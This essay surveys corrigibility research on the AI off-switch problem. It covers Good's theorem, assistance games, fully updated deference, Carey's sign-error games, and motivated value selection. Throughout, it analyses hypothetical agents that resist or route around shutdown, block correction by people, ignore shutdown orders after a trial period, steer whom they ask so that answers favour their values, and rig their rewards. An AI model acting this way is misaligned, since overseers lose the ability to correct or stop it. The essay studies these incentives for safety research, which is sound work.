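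Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, question two further assumptions. The first is that the possible observations exclude one another. In their example, an unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in 60 directions, and someone who glances at it can only narrow the hand's position to three neighbouring numbers. If the hand points at 53, they learn only that it points at 52, 53 or 54, two of which are even. Looking therefore supports "even" whenever the truth is odd, and "odd" whenever it is even. If bets on odd and even each cost 60 cents and pay a dollar, someone who looks will buy the losing bet. The off-switch game avoids this problem because the human either presses the switch or doesn't, and the robot can tell which.

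The other assumption is the *independence axiom*, which requires that if two acts have the same outcome in some event, that outcome makes no difference to which act is better. People who dislike variation in outcomes may violate the axiom and may then prefer not to receive free information. The probability-weighted sum satisfies the axiom, so Good's guarantee holds for it when the other assumptions are met. The guarantee may fail for an agent that combines its candidates by a rule that violates independence, such as maximin.

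### Listening to people and letting them decide

Good's theorem concerns an agent that makes an observation and then chooses for itself. In the off-switch game, the human's decision takes effect whether or not the robot agrees with it, so the theorem does not fully cover correction even where its assumptions hold.

This makes no difference if the human is rational. But suppose the human answers wrongly half the time, regardless of what the action is worth. A robot that is free to ignore the answer loses nothing by hearing it, so it acts anyway and gets 1. A robot bound by the answer gets only 3.5 − 3 = 0.5. Good's theorem therefore gives the robot a reason to ask for the human's opinion, but not always a reason to let the human decide.

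The formula for Δ implies that waiting is at least as good as acting when E[−U·(1 − π(U))] is not negative. This is equivalent to the robot itself expecting the action to do no good once the human has pressed the switch. The robot therefore defers to the human only when hearing "stop" would be enough to persuade it, which is a much weaker property than accepting corrections it disagrees with.

Ahmed and Salow defend *Conditionality*, a principle that resembles waiting more closely. Under this principle, a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely, even if it never learns the answer. For instance, someone might program a computer to place a bet according to what a coin is made of, without ever finding out the material. A robot that waits for a rational human similarly makes its action depend on whether U is positive. But under Conditionality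 the agent can choose how its act depends on the answer, or whether it depends at all. An off switch imposes one fixed pattern, so the principle does not require the car to defer to the toddler.

### Informative correction in the running case

The same reasoning changes the running case. Consider only policies A and B, and let p again be the agent's credence in v3. Policy A now means leaving the decision about v3 to the people and helping them with whatever successor they choose. If v3 is wrong, they remove it, and the correct candidate's score is 8. If v3 is correct, they recognise this with probability 1 − e and build a successor that serves v3, so the score is also 8. With probability e they wrongly remove v3, and the score is 0. These assumptions, like the original numbers, are invented for illustration.

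The expected score of allowing the decision is 8(1 − p) + 8p(1 − e), or 8(1 − pe). Blocking still scores 5, so the agent defers while pe is below 0.375.

| Credence in v3 | Allow, e = 1 | Allow, e = 0.5 | Allow, e = 0.1 | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 7.84 | 5 |
| 1/3 | 5.33 | 6.67 | 7.73 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 7.6 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 7.44 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 7.28 | 5 |

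The column for e = 1 reproduces the result for fixed credences, because people who remove v3 whether or not it is correct provide no evidence about it. The agent therefore blocks them once p exceeds 0.375. With e = 0.5, it defers up to a credence of 0.75. If e is below 0.375, it prefers A to B at every credence, because even an agent sure of v3 expects the people to agree with it often enough.

A low error rate also limits the effect of rescaling. If v3's column is ten times larger, allowing beats blocking by 3(1 − p) + 10p(3 − 8e). This is positive for any p when e is below 0.375. With e = 1, the agent blocks once p exceeds about 0.057.

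People can also make the opposite mistake and keep v3 when it is wrong. If they do so with probability f, and the successor then serves v3 alone, the score for allowing correction is 8(1 − pe − (1 − p)f). The agent defers as long as the overall probability that the people are mistaken, pe + (1 − p)f, is below 0.375.

The agent defers in fewer cases when policy E, serving v3 alone, is restored as an option. E scores 8p, so it beats allowing when pe exceeds 1 − p. At p = 0.7 and e = 0.5, for example, E scores 5.6 and allowing scores 5.2. An agent almost certain of v3 will therefore defer only if it also thinks the people almost never remove a correct v3.

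The threshold of 0.375 for pe applies only if the agent must choose before it knows what the people will conclude. Once they have rejected v3, its credence in v3 falls to pe/(1 − p + pe), and it prefers A to B only if this new credence is below 0.375. At p = 0.7 and e = 0.5 the new credence is about 0.54, so an agent that would have chosen A in advance now wants to block. For an agent to accept the verdict after hearing it, e must be below 0.6 if p = 0.5, and below about 0.07 if p = 0.9.

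The agent in the original case already foresees that the people will reject v3. If it is sure of this, the stricter condition applies, just as it does for an agent that has heard the verdict. How much it defers then depends on its own estimate of e, which may be far from the people's real error rate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that their robot can learn about U only from the switch, and that a robot with other sources might disable the switch and use those instead.

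### Other models of human error

The noisily rational human rarely makes serious mistakes. Later models allow other patterns of error.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* drops the assumption that the robot's belief is normally distributed and lets the human err at different rates on good and bad actions. It treats a mistaken human as a rational player with the opposite utility function, because when there are only two options, choosing the wrong one is the same as minimising utility.

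Let P⁺ be the probability that the action is good, G its average value when good, and r⁺ the probability that the human then makes the right decision. Let P⁻, L and r⁻ be the corresponding figures for a bad action, with L the average size of the loss. The expected utility of waiting is

P⁺·r⁺·G − P⁻·(1 − r⁻)·L

The theorem as printed has r⁻ where it should have 1 − r⁻, but its proof uses the correct term. Acting is better than waiting when the value lost on good actions that the human stops, P⁺(1 − r⁺)G, exceeds the harm avoided on bad ones, P⁻·r⁻·L.

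In the example with payoffs of 10 and −20, if the human stops every bad action, the robot prefers to wait unless the human also stops more than six in seven of the good ones. If the human allows every good action, the robot never has a reason to bypass the switch, however many bad actions the human also allows, because waiting can only prevent harm. If the human errs equally often on good and bad actions, the robot waits until the error rate exceeds 6/13, or about 46 per cent.

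The formula is less general than the article claims. It multiplies the average value of a good action by the average probability that the human allows it, which is valid only if the two are uncorrelated. Suppose a good action is worth 1 or 19 with equal probability, and the human allows only the more valuable one. The formula gives 0.5 × 10 = 5, but the true average is 0.5 × 19 = 9.5. A human who errs mainly when little is at stake is therefore more useful to the robot than the formula implies.

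In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) find it counterintuitive that a human would minimise utility. They also point out that the robot in that model never learns the human's preferences. In a *signalling game*, one player has private information and sends a message to another, who then acts. In their game, the message is a set of choices the human has made, such as which of two risotto recipes tastes better. The robot estimates the human's utility function from these choices and can then carry out a new proposal, keep the status quo, or let the human decide between them.

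They model the human as *boundedly rational*, meaning rational within cognitive limits, in two ways. One model adds random noise to the utility of each option, so the human often errs when two options are close in utility and rarely when they are far apart. In the other, the human declines to choose when the difference between two options is below a limit of discernibility, and the model subtracts a small penalty for indecision.

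In both versions, a robot has no reason to avoid supervision by a rational human. If the human is boundedly rational, the robot generally defers only if it is uncertain about the human's utility function, and even then it may not. The exception is in the version with a limit of discernibility, where a robot without uncertainty can still defer when the options are clearly different, because the human then makes no mistake. If communication has a cost, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational human.

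Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy choices. Robots that kept only a single best estimate of the utility function never deferred, while robots that kept a probability distribution sometimes did. The simulations illustrate the theorem rather than test it independently, because every robot chose by calculating the same expected utilities. Some of the robots that did not defer kept the status quo, which is not really resistance to correction.

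The model also covers a human with several utility functions, where one option can be better on one function and worse on another. One option *dominates* another if it beats it by the chosen standard of comparison across the functions. A robot facing a rational human never finds that acting or doing nothing dominates deferring. But this doesn't make deferring the best choice, because acting may also be undominated, and the theory doesn't settle whether the robot will act or defer.

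In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the same three researchers argue that developers can make people look less reliable than they are. Developers often train a language model by asking people to choose the better of two answers, without letting them reply that neither is better. Someone forced to choose between incomparable options may choose differently on another occasion. A robot that assumes a single utility function will treat the reversal as an error, even though the person has made no mistake about either option. It will then have less reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose that robots learn from choices that let people treat options as incomparable.

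## When deference runs out: full updating and omitted truth

An agent that defers because people know something it doesn't has less reason to defer as it learns more. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the *problem of fully updated deference*. He described it in an article for the explanatory website Arbital, which *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* lists among his work there. He criticizes a scheme in which an AI has several possible utility functions and believes that people know more than it does about which is right. People could then tell the AI that it should let them switch it off because they can serve its own goal better without it.

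### Why the agent would first accept shutdown

Yudkowsky gives the agent a *meta-utility function*, written ΔU, which contains the agent's credences in the candidate utility functions and the rule for updating them on evidence. In *Ideal target* (2017), he uses the title phrase for the function the agent would arrive at after learning everything it could. If chocolate is worth 8 in worlds where the sky is blue and 5 in other worlds, the ideal target assigns it 8, because the sky is blue.

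In the main example, ΔU gives a credence of one third to each of three candidates, U1, U2 and U3. The argument makes two assumptions about them:

- No single outcome is close to the best for all three. That is, there is no outcome x for which U1(x), U2(x) and U3(x) are all near their maximum. Otherwise the agent could choose x and ignore the question of which candidate is right.
- People's behaviour depends on which candidate is right. If U2 is correct, people left to themselves bring about an outcome h2 that scores fairly well under U2, and similarly for the other two.

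Suppose the agent starts to favour U1 and acts on it, and then sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. By the second assumption, they would not do this if U1 were correct. The agent therefore drops U1 and divides its credence equally between U2 and U3. It can carry on with U1, switch to U2, switch to U3, pursue an equal mixture of U2 and U3, or shut down. Let m be the best outcome it can reach by the standard of the mixture. Shutting down is the best of the five options if

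0.5·U2(h2) + 0.5·U3(h3) > 0.5·U2(m) + 0.5·U3(m)

The agent doesn't need to check the other three options separately, because by the standard of the mixture none of them can beat m.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute, gives a more concrete version. The agent thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the switch. If the agent now guesses between the other two, it has an even chance of being right. If it makes half of each, it is certain to get half of the possible value. Shutting down is better if people would achieve more than half of that value by themselves. With a hundred equally likely candidates that have nothing in common, that threshold would fall to about one per cent.

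The agent will therefore defer even if people are much worse than it at getting results and want something slightly different from every candidate. But their actions must score reasonably well on whichever candidate is correct. In Yudkowsky's counterexample, the only candidates are paperclips and staples, and a universe filled half with each would probably score better on average than anything people are likely to do.

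One reader of the article pointed out that after the shutdown, people would probably have help from other AI systems, perhaps including a repaired version of the same agent. This help makes h2 and h3 better and shutdown more attractive, although the agent must then judge whether it can trust the repaired version.

### Why it would rather watch people and carry on

The five options omit a sixth. The agent can avoid being shut down, gather evidence until it knows as much as it can about which candidate is right, and then optimise the result. Let a2 be the outcome it reaches if it finds out that U2 is correct, and a3 the outcome if it finds out that U3 is correct. If it can find out for certain, this plan is worth

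0.5·U2(a2) + 0.5·U3(a3)

which is more than shutting down is worth if the agent, once informed, would serve each candidate better than people would.

Suppose the agent scores 10 by optimising the correct candidate, 0 by optimising the wrong one, and 5 by optimising an equal mixture of the two, while people score 7 if it shuts down. Shutting down is then better than optimising the mixture. Staying on and learning which candidate is correct scores 10 if the learning is perfect, and is still better than shutting down if the agent identifies the correct candidate more than 70 per cent of the time.

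The observation that made shutdown attractive also makes the sixth option possible. If people's behaviour depends on which candidate utility function is right, the agent can learn which one is right by watching people or asking them. In the paperclip story, it asks people for their favourite colour, learns that it is red, and then no longer needs them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on the robot having no such other source of information. *The Veto Variable* (2026) counts this as a third condition for deference, alongside the agent's calibrated uncertainty about its objective and its trust in people's decisions. A designer would have to control both what the agent believes and where it can get information.

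In the running case, the two choices may score nearly the same. In the version where people's decision carries information, allowing the correction has an expected score of 8(1 − pe), where p is the credence in v3 and e is the probability that people wrongly remove a correct v3. Under a new policy, the agent blocks the correction, studies the people, and then serves the candidate it finds most likely. If this policy scores 8 when the agent picks the correct candidate and 0 otherwise, its expected score is 8(1 − q), where q is the agent's chance of picking wrongly.

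With p = 0.5 and e = 0.1, allowing the correction scores 7.6. An agent that expects to be wrong only 1 per cent of the time after its studies would score 7.92 by blocking, so it blocks. If it can still find out what the people would have decided, it can adopt their verdict, so it need not be wrong more often than they are. It then defers only if blocking itself lowers the score, here by at least 0.32, or if people with its help would achieve more than it could alone. If it could reach only 7 alone, blocking would score 6.93 and it would defer.

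### Why it resists before it has learned anything

The agent has a reason to resist shutdown even before it has finished learning. It chooses between whole plans, and "stay on, learn, then act" already has the higher expected utility at the start. To carry out that plan, it must avoid being shut down now.

Yudkowsky also argues for this from how a Bayesian agent's beliefs change. Such an agent's current credence in a claim equals the average of the credences it expects to have later, so it can't predict that evidence will move it in a particular direction. If the designers can foresee that the agent will want to act without human interference after seeing all the evidence, a sufficiently capable agent can foresee this too, and it then behaves as though it had already updated. It only needs to know that it will prefer its own optimisation to the designers', not which candidate it will settle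 on. Yudkowsky thinks human-level reasoning, or perhaps less, would be enough to see this.

The agent has the same incentive to protect its way of learning what is valuable. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* separates facts about the world, which any capable agent would want to know, from the rule that turns those facts into a utility function. Alien programmers would use the same Bayes' rule as we do, but they would write a different rule for finding out what is valuable. If the designers make a mistake in that rule and later try to change it, the change would lead the agent towards a different ideal target. The agent therefore has the same reason to resist the change as an agent with a single known utility function.

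This limits how well uncertainty about utility functions can keep an agent open to correction. The agent may let people tell it which of its candidate utility functions is right but still resist when they try to add one that is missing.

### Why making people uninformative does not help

If learning from people ends an agent's deference, a designer might try to make the agent believe that it can't learn from them. Yudkowsky argues that this belief removes the agent's reason to defer.

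Suppose people would bring about the same outcome h whether U2 or U3 were correct, so their actions don't reveal which one is. Shutting down is then worth 0.5·U2(h) + 0.5·U3(h). But of the outcomes the agent can reach, m has the highest such average. If the agent can do anything that people can do, m is at least as good as h, so the agent has no reason to shut down. Even if h does well on both utility functions, it is a compromise that the agent could match or improve on.

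This proof does not distinguish what people reveal from what they eventually do, but the two can differ. People might keep the correct function in a sealed envelope and open it only after the agent is off. The agent would learn nothing from their behaviour beforehand, but h2 and h3 would still differ. It would then have a reason to shut down, provided it could not open the envelope, persuade someone to open it, or work out the contents otherwise. This protection depends on keeping the contents secret from an agent that has an incentive to discover them and may be more capable of doing so than its designers are of preventing it.

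Another possibility is that no observation bears on which candidate is right. The Arbital article *Moral Uncertainty* (unrelated to the book of that name) gives the example of a fair quantum coin flipped inside a sealed box that is then destroyed. The correct function is U1 if the coin came up heads and U2 if it came up tails. Because the agent can never learn the result, its credences stay fixed, and it behaves as if its only utility function were 0.5·U1 + 0.5·U2.

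People who reach for the shutdown button believe that the agent will still be wrong after it has considered all the evidence, including the fact that they are reaching for it. To defer to them, the agent would need to believe the same about itself. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning doesn't produce that belief, because the agent uses whatever it learns from people to improve its estimate and then trusts the improved estimate. Yudkowsky does not claim that this problem is insoluble.

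Yudkowsky compares this to the Death in Damascus puzzle. A traveller must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has announced that whichever city the traveller chooses will be the wrong one. An agent that expected every conclusion it reached about its values to be mistaken might find that shutting down was its best option. He offers this as a research direction and has no worked-out design.

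### Is the trouble only a bad prior?

Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, thinks the argument rests on a misunderstanding of the proposal. In the Astral Codex Ten exchange, he objects that the agent becomes certain of a terrible utility function only because somebody gave it a prior (its credences before any evidence) in which people want one of three colours of paperclip and everything else has probability zero. He thinks the argument repeats the familiar point that an agent with a fixed, known utility function won't want to be switched off.

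Ivan Vendrov makes a similar objection. The three candidates in Yudkowsky's example don't include the people's true utility function, and anyone who favours utility uncertainty would agree that they must. A prior that includes it is easy to describe in the abstract, since the Solomonoff prior gives some probability to every computer program, and more to shorter ones. Computing with such a prior may be hopelessly difficult, but Vendrov regards that as a separate problem.

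Vendrov then asks what problem remains once the true function is in the set. The agent refuses to shut down because it expects to do better than people would, as judged by every candidate function. If it is right, shutting it down would be bad by the people's own true values. Its refusal therefore harms them only if it is mistaken, and more capable systems should make fewer mistakes. Vendrov accepts that the mistake could come from an error in the source code, but says that this threatens almost any approach to alignment. He is more concerned that developers will select systems for effective action rather than for accurate beliefs, because maintaining accuracy takes resources.

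The first half of this argument seems right. If the candidate set contains the truth and the agent learns correctly, its resistance need not lead to a bad outcome. But people trying to switch the agent off can't tell whether it is right or confidently wrong, because it would resist in both cases.

The second half is weaker. One commenter replied that the meta-utility function partly determines what the agent counts as a mistake. A more capable agent predicts outcomes better, but that doesn't lead it to replace its rule for deciding what is valuable. Another commenter asked how an agent with the Solomonoff prior would learn. A program that scores outcomes doesn't predict what a camera will record, so an observation can't support one program over another. The agent also needs assumptions about how people with given values behave, which a broad prior over utility functions doesn't supply.

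Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, answers that the difficulty Vendrov sets aside is the main one. Once the agent has updated on everything, uncertainty no longer makes it corrigible, so the designers still need a learning procedure that gives the right answer in the limit of infinite data. Many researchers expect this to be very hard. Some have accepted that the priors will be wrong, or that the data cannot identify what people value, and they became interested in corrigibility because it might let them avoid solving those problems. An approach that works only once the problems are solved does not help them.

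Yudkowsky makes a similar argument in reply to Russell. He says a rule that correctly learned everything people value would produce an aligned *sovereign*, an AI so good that nobody would need to stop it. But the AI would still not be corrigible, and if the programmers had left out one line of code, it would not let them add it. Russell had objected to critics who say learning "just" moves the problem up a level. He argued that writing down an algorithm for square roots is real progress over guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that a learning rule is almost certainly simpler than a full description of human values, but he denies that anyone knows the right rule or that learning makes a wrong one easier to fix.

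The disagreement about the prior is therefore partly about the purpose of correction. Russell and Vendrov want the agent to act well when its designers have set up the learning problem properly, while Christiano and Yudkowsky want protection when the designers have set it up badly. Uncertainty over candidate utility functions can help with the first aim, but the argument from full updating shows that it doesn't achieve the second.

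### How long deference might last

Even if deference eventually runs out, it may last long enough to be useful. Russell describes an agent that starts from a weak prior and converges gradually. While it can still learn, it acts cautiously, asks permission and observes. He also points out that staying on to observe is itself an action, so the off-switch result applies to it. There is little to worry about if observing is guaranteed to be harmless, but if it might use scarce resources or block a railway line, the agent has a reason to ask first.

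Yudkowsky replies that an agent stops exploring, even while still uncertain, once it expects to lose more by gathering further information than it would gain. It then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. The agent can foresee this point and protect itself in advance. He expects the average to be far from human values for any learning rule that people currently know how to state.

When the prior omits the true utility function, the danger depends greatly on how far off the agent would be. Russell considers a prior that excludes the true function but includes one so similar that optimising it gives people 99.9 per cent of the utility they could have had, which is probably far more than they could achieve unaided. The agent would still resist correction, as Astral Codex Ten notes, but people would lose little by failing to correct it. However, Russell's 0.1 per cent is a loss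 in results, and a small error in writing the function down can cause a much larger loss. In Carey's example, one wrong sign turns a loss of 50 into an apparent gain of 54.

Christiano also allows for this limited optimism. He reports that Russell, in conversation, hoped cognitive science could keep up with AI, so that at each stage people have a model of human values good enough to act on. Christiano finds this plausible mainly as a brief stopgap, or if AI systems do much of the cognitive science. He also thinks an agent might learn that people want it to be corrigible, in which case full updating would not be much of a problem. But he is less hopeful that uncertainty would prevent the worst failures. He thinks that if an AI killed everyone, the cause would probably not be uncertainty about whether people would mind, since that is one of the more obvious facts about them.

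Another reply rejects the demand for endless deference as impossible for a Bayesian reasoner to meet. The reasoner would have to let people keep changing their minds, and its own, without ever concluding that they were confused or not telling the truth. On this view, a system that reasons about as well as people or better will eventually serve their values at least as well as they could by correcting it. It will then treat them as a source of data and defer beyond that only out of politeness. Its updating will never be quite complete, so people can still correct it, but they will need increasingly detailed evidence that something is wrong.

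This is a fair description of what Bayesian reasoning implies, and in the running case the standard rises quickly. For an agent to accept people's rejection of v3, e must be no higher than about 7 per cent at a prior credence of 0.9, and no higher than about 0.6 per cent at 0.99. The problem is that the agent applies this standard itself. Well-designed and faulty agents both require stronger evidence as they grow more confident, but a faulty agent may be unable to recognise that evidence.

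### Carey's sign-error games

Carey's games show this failure in a setting small enough to calculate. The risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, and the safe alternative is worth 1. With probability 0.5, θ is 1 and the risky action is worth −50. Independently, with probability 0.1, a sign error makes the agent read the minus as a plus. Both happen in 5 per cent of games.

The first game has no button, so the human can only recommend an action. Recommendations do not change what the faulty agent does, so the 5 per cent of games with that agent contribute −2.5 to the human's expected reward. Because no game yields more than 2, the expected reward is negative whatever strategy the human uses. With the best recommendations, it is about −1.05.

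If the agent is free to ignore the shutdown option, the reward stays at −2.5. Hard-coding the agent to obey shutdown instructions makes a positive reward possible again. The human recommends the safe alternative, then orders a shutdown if the agent has taken the risky path. A working agent follows the recommendation and earns 1, while a faulty one shuts down and earns 0, so the expected reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

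If there is a path around the button, the faulty agent takes it. The agent believes that people occasionally press buttons by mistake, and it calculates that a rational human would never stop it, so it concludes that the button can only do harm. The loss of 50 occurs again in 5 per cent of games, which makes the expected reward negative again. Carey also tries compensating the agent for shutting down, a method called utility indifference, but his simple versions don't reliably solve the problem.

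The theorems about deference are consistent with these results because they assume that the agent has the correct posterior, meaning the credences that follow from a correct prior and the evidence. Carey's faulty agent has the wrong posterior, and more evidence doesn't bring it closer to the truth.

A little more doubt would have been enough to make the faulty agent defer in this case. Suppose it had assigned 1 per cent credence to the sign error and expected the human to recommend the wrong action once in 200 times. The human would recommend the safe alternative about half the time if the agent's sign were wrong, but only by mistake if it were right. On hearing that recommendation, the agent would value the risky action at about −11 and choose the safe alternative.

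This calculation supports Russell and Vendrov on the importance of the prior. But it works because the designers have thought of sign errors, and Carey argues that they won't think of everything. He says that wrong priors and discount rates could cause the same failure, and that designers would have to make the agent uncertain about everything that could matter. Since exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, the designers would need approximations, each of which could contain bugs.

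Checking the agent's model may not find the bug either. Carey considers a safeguard by Smitha Milli and colleagues in which the agent obeys people for a trial period and tests how well its model predicts their choices. It starts to decide for itself only if the predictions are good. Suppose the agent represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It sees people choose that action every time, so its predictions look perfect. After passing the trial, it performs the bad version every time. If the good version was shutting down, the agent will permanently ignore shutdown orders.

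Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". The button should depend on a small, simple module that people can verify, and should work even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong. The last main game shows that the rest of the agent must also have no incentive to avoid the module.

### Which error does the damage

Including a mistaken utility function among the candidates is the least serious of the possible errors if nothing else is wrong. If the correct function is also in the set and the agent understands how people's behaviour depends on their values, evidence will tend to eliminate the mistaken one. The agent may resist shutdown in the meantime, but it ends up pursuing the right thing. If no evidence can distinguish the mistaken function from the correct one, as with the destroyed coin, the mistaken function does lasting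 damage because it keeps its share of the weighted sum.

Yudkowsky's argument leads to disaster most directly when the agent's candidates omit the correct utility function, as they do for Carey's faulty agent. Suppose that in the running case the correct function is v4, which the agent has never considered. If people are free to correct the agent, they build a successor that serves v4, and the result scores 4 under each of v1, v2 and v3. Blocking the correction scores 5 under each. Blocking therefore has the higher expected score however the agent divides its credence among the three, and no evidence about which of them is right can change its choice.

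*Revisiting the shutdown problem* reaches a more hopeful result for agents that care about human preferences. When people ask such an agent to shut down, the request is evidence that carrying on would be dangerous. If a catastrophe is possible, many of these agents will prefer to be shut down. An agent that still resists must be badly confused about morality and human preferences, or largely unconcerned about them, even when people have stated their preferences emphatically. The agent that wants to make paperclips in people's favourite colour fits this description, and so does Carey's. Both receive the request, but neither has a candidate utility function under which it means that the whole project is wrong.

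An agent can also have the correct function in its set but a wrong model of people. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, deference depends on the agent's confidence in its own decision and in the human's. An agent that underestimates people may dismiss a correction it should accept. In the running case with p = 0.5, an agent that believes e is 0.9 when it is 0.1 values allowing the correction at 4.4 instead of 7.6, so it blocks the correction.

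Full updating can also end at the wrong candidate if the agent's model of people is wrong. Scott Alexander mentions in Astral Codex Ten that he rewrote an article several times while frowning and cursing the keyboard, and asks whether this reveals a preference for frowning and cursing. Suppose a woman wants to finish a report but puts it off on six days out of ten. An agent considers two candidates, that she values the report and that she values putting it off, and assumes that on any day she does what she values with probability 0.9. Each day of delay multiplies the odds that she values putting it off by nine, and each day of work divides them by nine. If the odds start even, they are 81 to 1 in favour of the wrong candidate after ten days and 6,561 to 1 after twenty.

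Adding more utility functions to the prior would not have helped, because the true function was in the set throughout. A better reasoner with the same model of her behaviour would not have helped either, because it would only have collected more days of data and become more certain. This case fits neither of Vendrov's two categories, a prior that omits the truth and mistakes that become rarer with ability.

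## Steering the evidence about which utility function is right

An agent that learns from people can usually influence what they tell it by choosing whom to ask, when to ask and how to word the question. It can therefore bias their answers without stopping anyone from correcting it. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on how it uses their answers in its reasoning.

### Two advisers

In an example separate from the running case, an agent has a credence of 0.5 in each of two utility functions, v1 and v2. Fulfilling v1 is worth 10 and fulfilling v2 is worth 4. The agent can consult Ann, who always answers "v1", or Ben, who always answers "v2".

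If the answer defines the goal, asking Ann gives the agent a goal worth 10 and asking Ben gives it one worth 4. So the agent asks Ann, and if only Ben were nearby, it would give up almost 6 units to reach her.

Now suppose the answer is evidence about a fact that the agent cannot change, and only fulfilling the correct function counts. Ann says "v1" whether or not v1 is correct, so her answer leaves the credence at 0.5, and so does Ben's. After asking either of them, the agent pursues v1 and expects 0.5 × 10 = 5, so it gains nothing by choosing which adviser to ask.

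A milder bias doesn't help either. Suppose Dan always answers "v1" when v1 is correct, but also half the time when v2 is. The agent hears "v1" with probability 0.75, and its credence in v1 then rises to 2/3. Otherwise it hears "v2", and its credence in v1 falls to 0. The average of the two credences, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.5, because Dan's bias makes him answer "v1" more often but also makes that answer weaker evidence. Asking Dan still raises the agent's expected score to 6, and asking an adviser who is always right would raise it to 7. This is the ordinary benefit of information in Good's theorem, and it gives the agent a reason to look for accurate advisers but not for ones who favour v1.

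### Motivated value selection

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, studies agents that learn their values from programmers, other people or their surroundings while acting on the values they already have. He calls them *value-selecting agents*. *Motivated value selection* occurs when such an agent lets its current values influence which values it will learn. The agent might question people when they are tired, ask leading questions, or bribe someone to give the answer it wants.

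Armstrong's agent has a probability distribution over utility functions. Let C(u) be the statement that u is the correct one. Given its evidence e, the agent picks the action a that maximises

Σ_w P(w | e, a) · Σ_u P(C(u) | w) · u(w)

Here w ranges over possible worlds, and each world includes the answers the agent receives in it. The formula therefore evaluates each future by the credences the agent would have in that future.

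Armstrong shows why this matters with an agent that gives equal credence to two views, that it should bake cakes and that it should kill people. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and asking its programmer would settle which view is right. If it evaluates both futures by its present credences, asking scores 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1. Killing three people without asking scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the agent doesn't ask. With the formula above, asking scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

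The formula is not enough if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it knows that the programmer will say "cake", but its credences stay even until it hears the words. Asking then scores 1 and not asking scores 1.5, so it prefers to remain officially ignorant. If cakes were the easier option, it would be eager to ask, and would give up some utility to get the answer. To prevent both problems, Armstrong requires that for every action a and every candidate u

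E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u))

He calls this *conservation of expected ethics*. An agent that meets it and knows it will hear "cake" must already believe "cake".

Even this leaves a gap. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing and one of the other, and will find out which is easy before it acts. It expects to score 1.5. A reliable source then offers to tell it that the right option is the hard one, which would lower its expected score to 1. The agent would rather not hear this, although hearing it would leave its credence in each option at 0.5. Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition so that it also holds given any fact h:

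E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h)

If asking would teach the agent that the hard option is the right one, the condition requires the agent to believe this already, so it gains nothing by avoiding the question. Armstrong argues for the condition from these examples but does not prove it as a theorem. He also says that it isn't clear how to build an agent that meets the condition, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

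The theorem Armstrong does prove is about a different design, which has one utility function at a time and switches when it receives a signal. At each switch the agent gets a compensating constant that cancels what it expects to gain or lose. In the two-adviser example, acquiring v1 would be worth 10 − 10 = 0 and acquiring v2 would be worth 4 − 4 = 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer Ann to Ben. But it also has no reason to avoid biasing the choice, so a tiny advantage by its current values would decide whom it asks. Armstrong acknowledges that this agent would sacrifice anything it will value later for a slight gain now.

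Armstrong (2016), in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, found a further problem with the simpler condition. An agent could build a robot that rewires people at random to give one answer or the other, or one that predicts what people will say and rewires them to say the opposite. If the agent starts out evenly split, neither robot changes the agent's expected credence, so the simpler condition allows both. The stronger condition would exclude both, provided h can be the fact that people would have answered "v1" if left alone. Given that fact, honest asking takes the credence in v1 to 1, random rewiring leaves it at 0.5 on average, and reversal takes it to 0. The designers would then need to specify what counts as leaving people alone.

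### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) turns these ideas into general definitions. An agent takes actions and receives observations, and the full sequence of both is a *history*, h. A *learning process* is a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions for each complete history. An *environment*, μ, determines which observations follow which actions, and the agent has a prior over environments.

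A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines how likely each reward function is. The agent then learns about its reward function only by learning which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

A process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy can't change the reward function that it expects to end up with. This expected function is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. At any point, it must be the same whichever policy the agent follows from then on. Otherwise the process is *riggable*.

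The paper's running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. If the child knows that both parents would give the same answer but not which answer, the process is uninfluenceable, since asking either one reveals the same fact. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can determine the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

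If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable, because each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". But it is still influenceable. In the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother would make banking certainly right and asking the father would make it certainly wrong, so the environment alone can't determine the career.

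An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, it can take an action that swaps the rewards but not the sides. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards.

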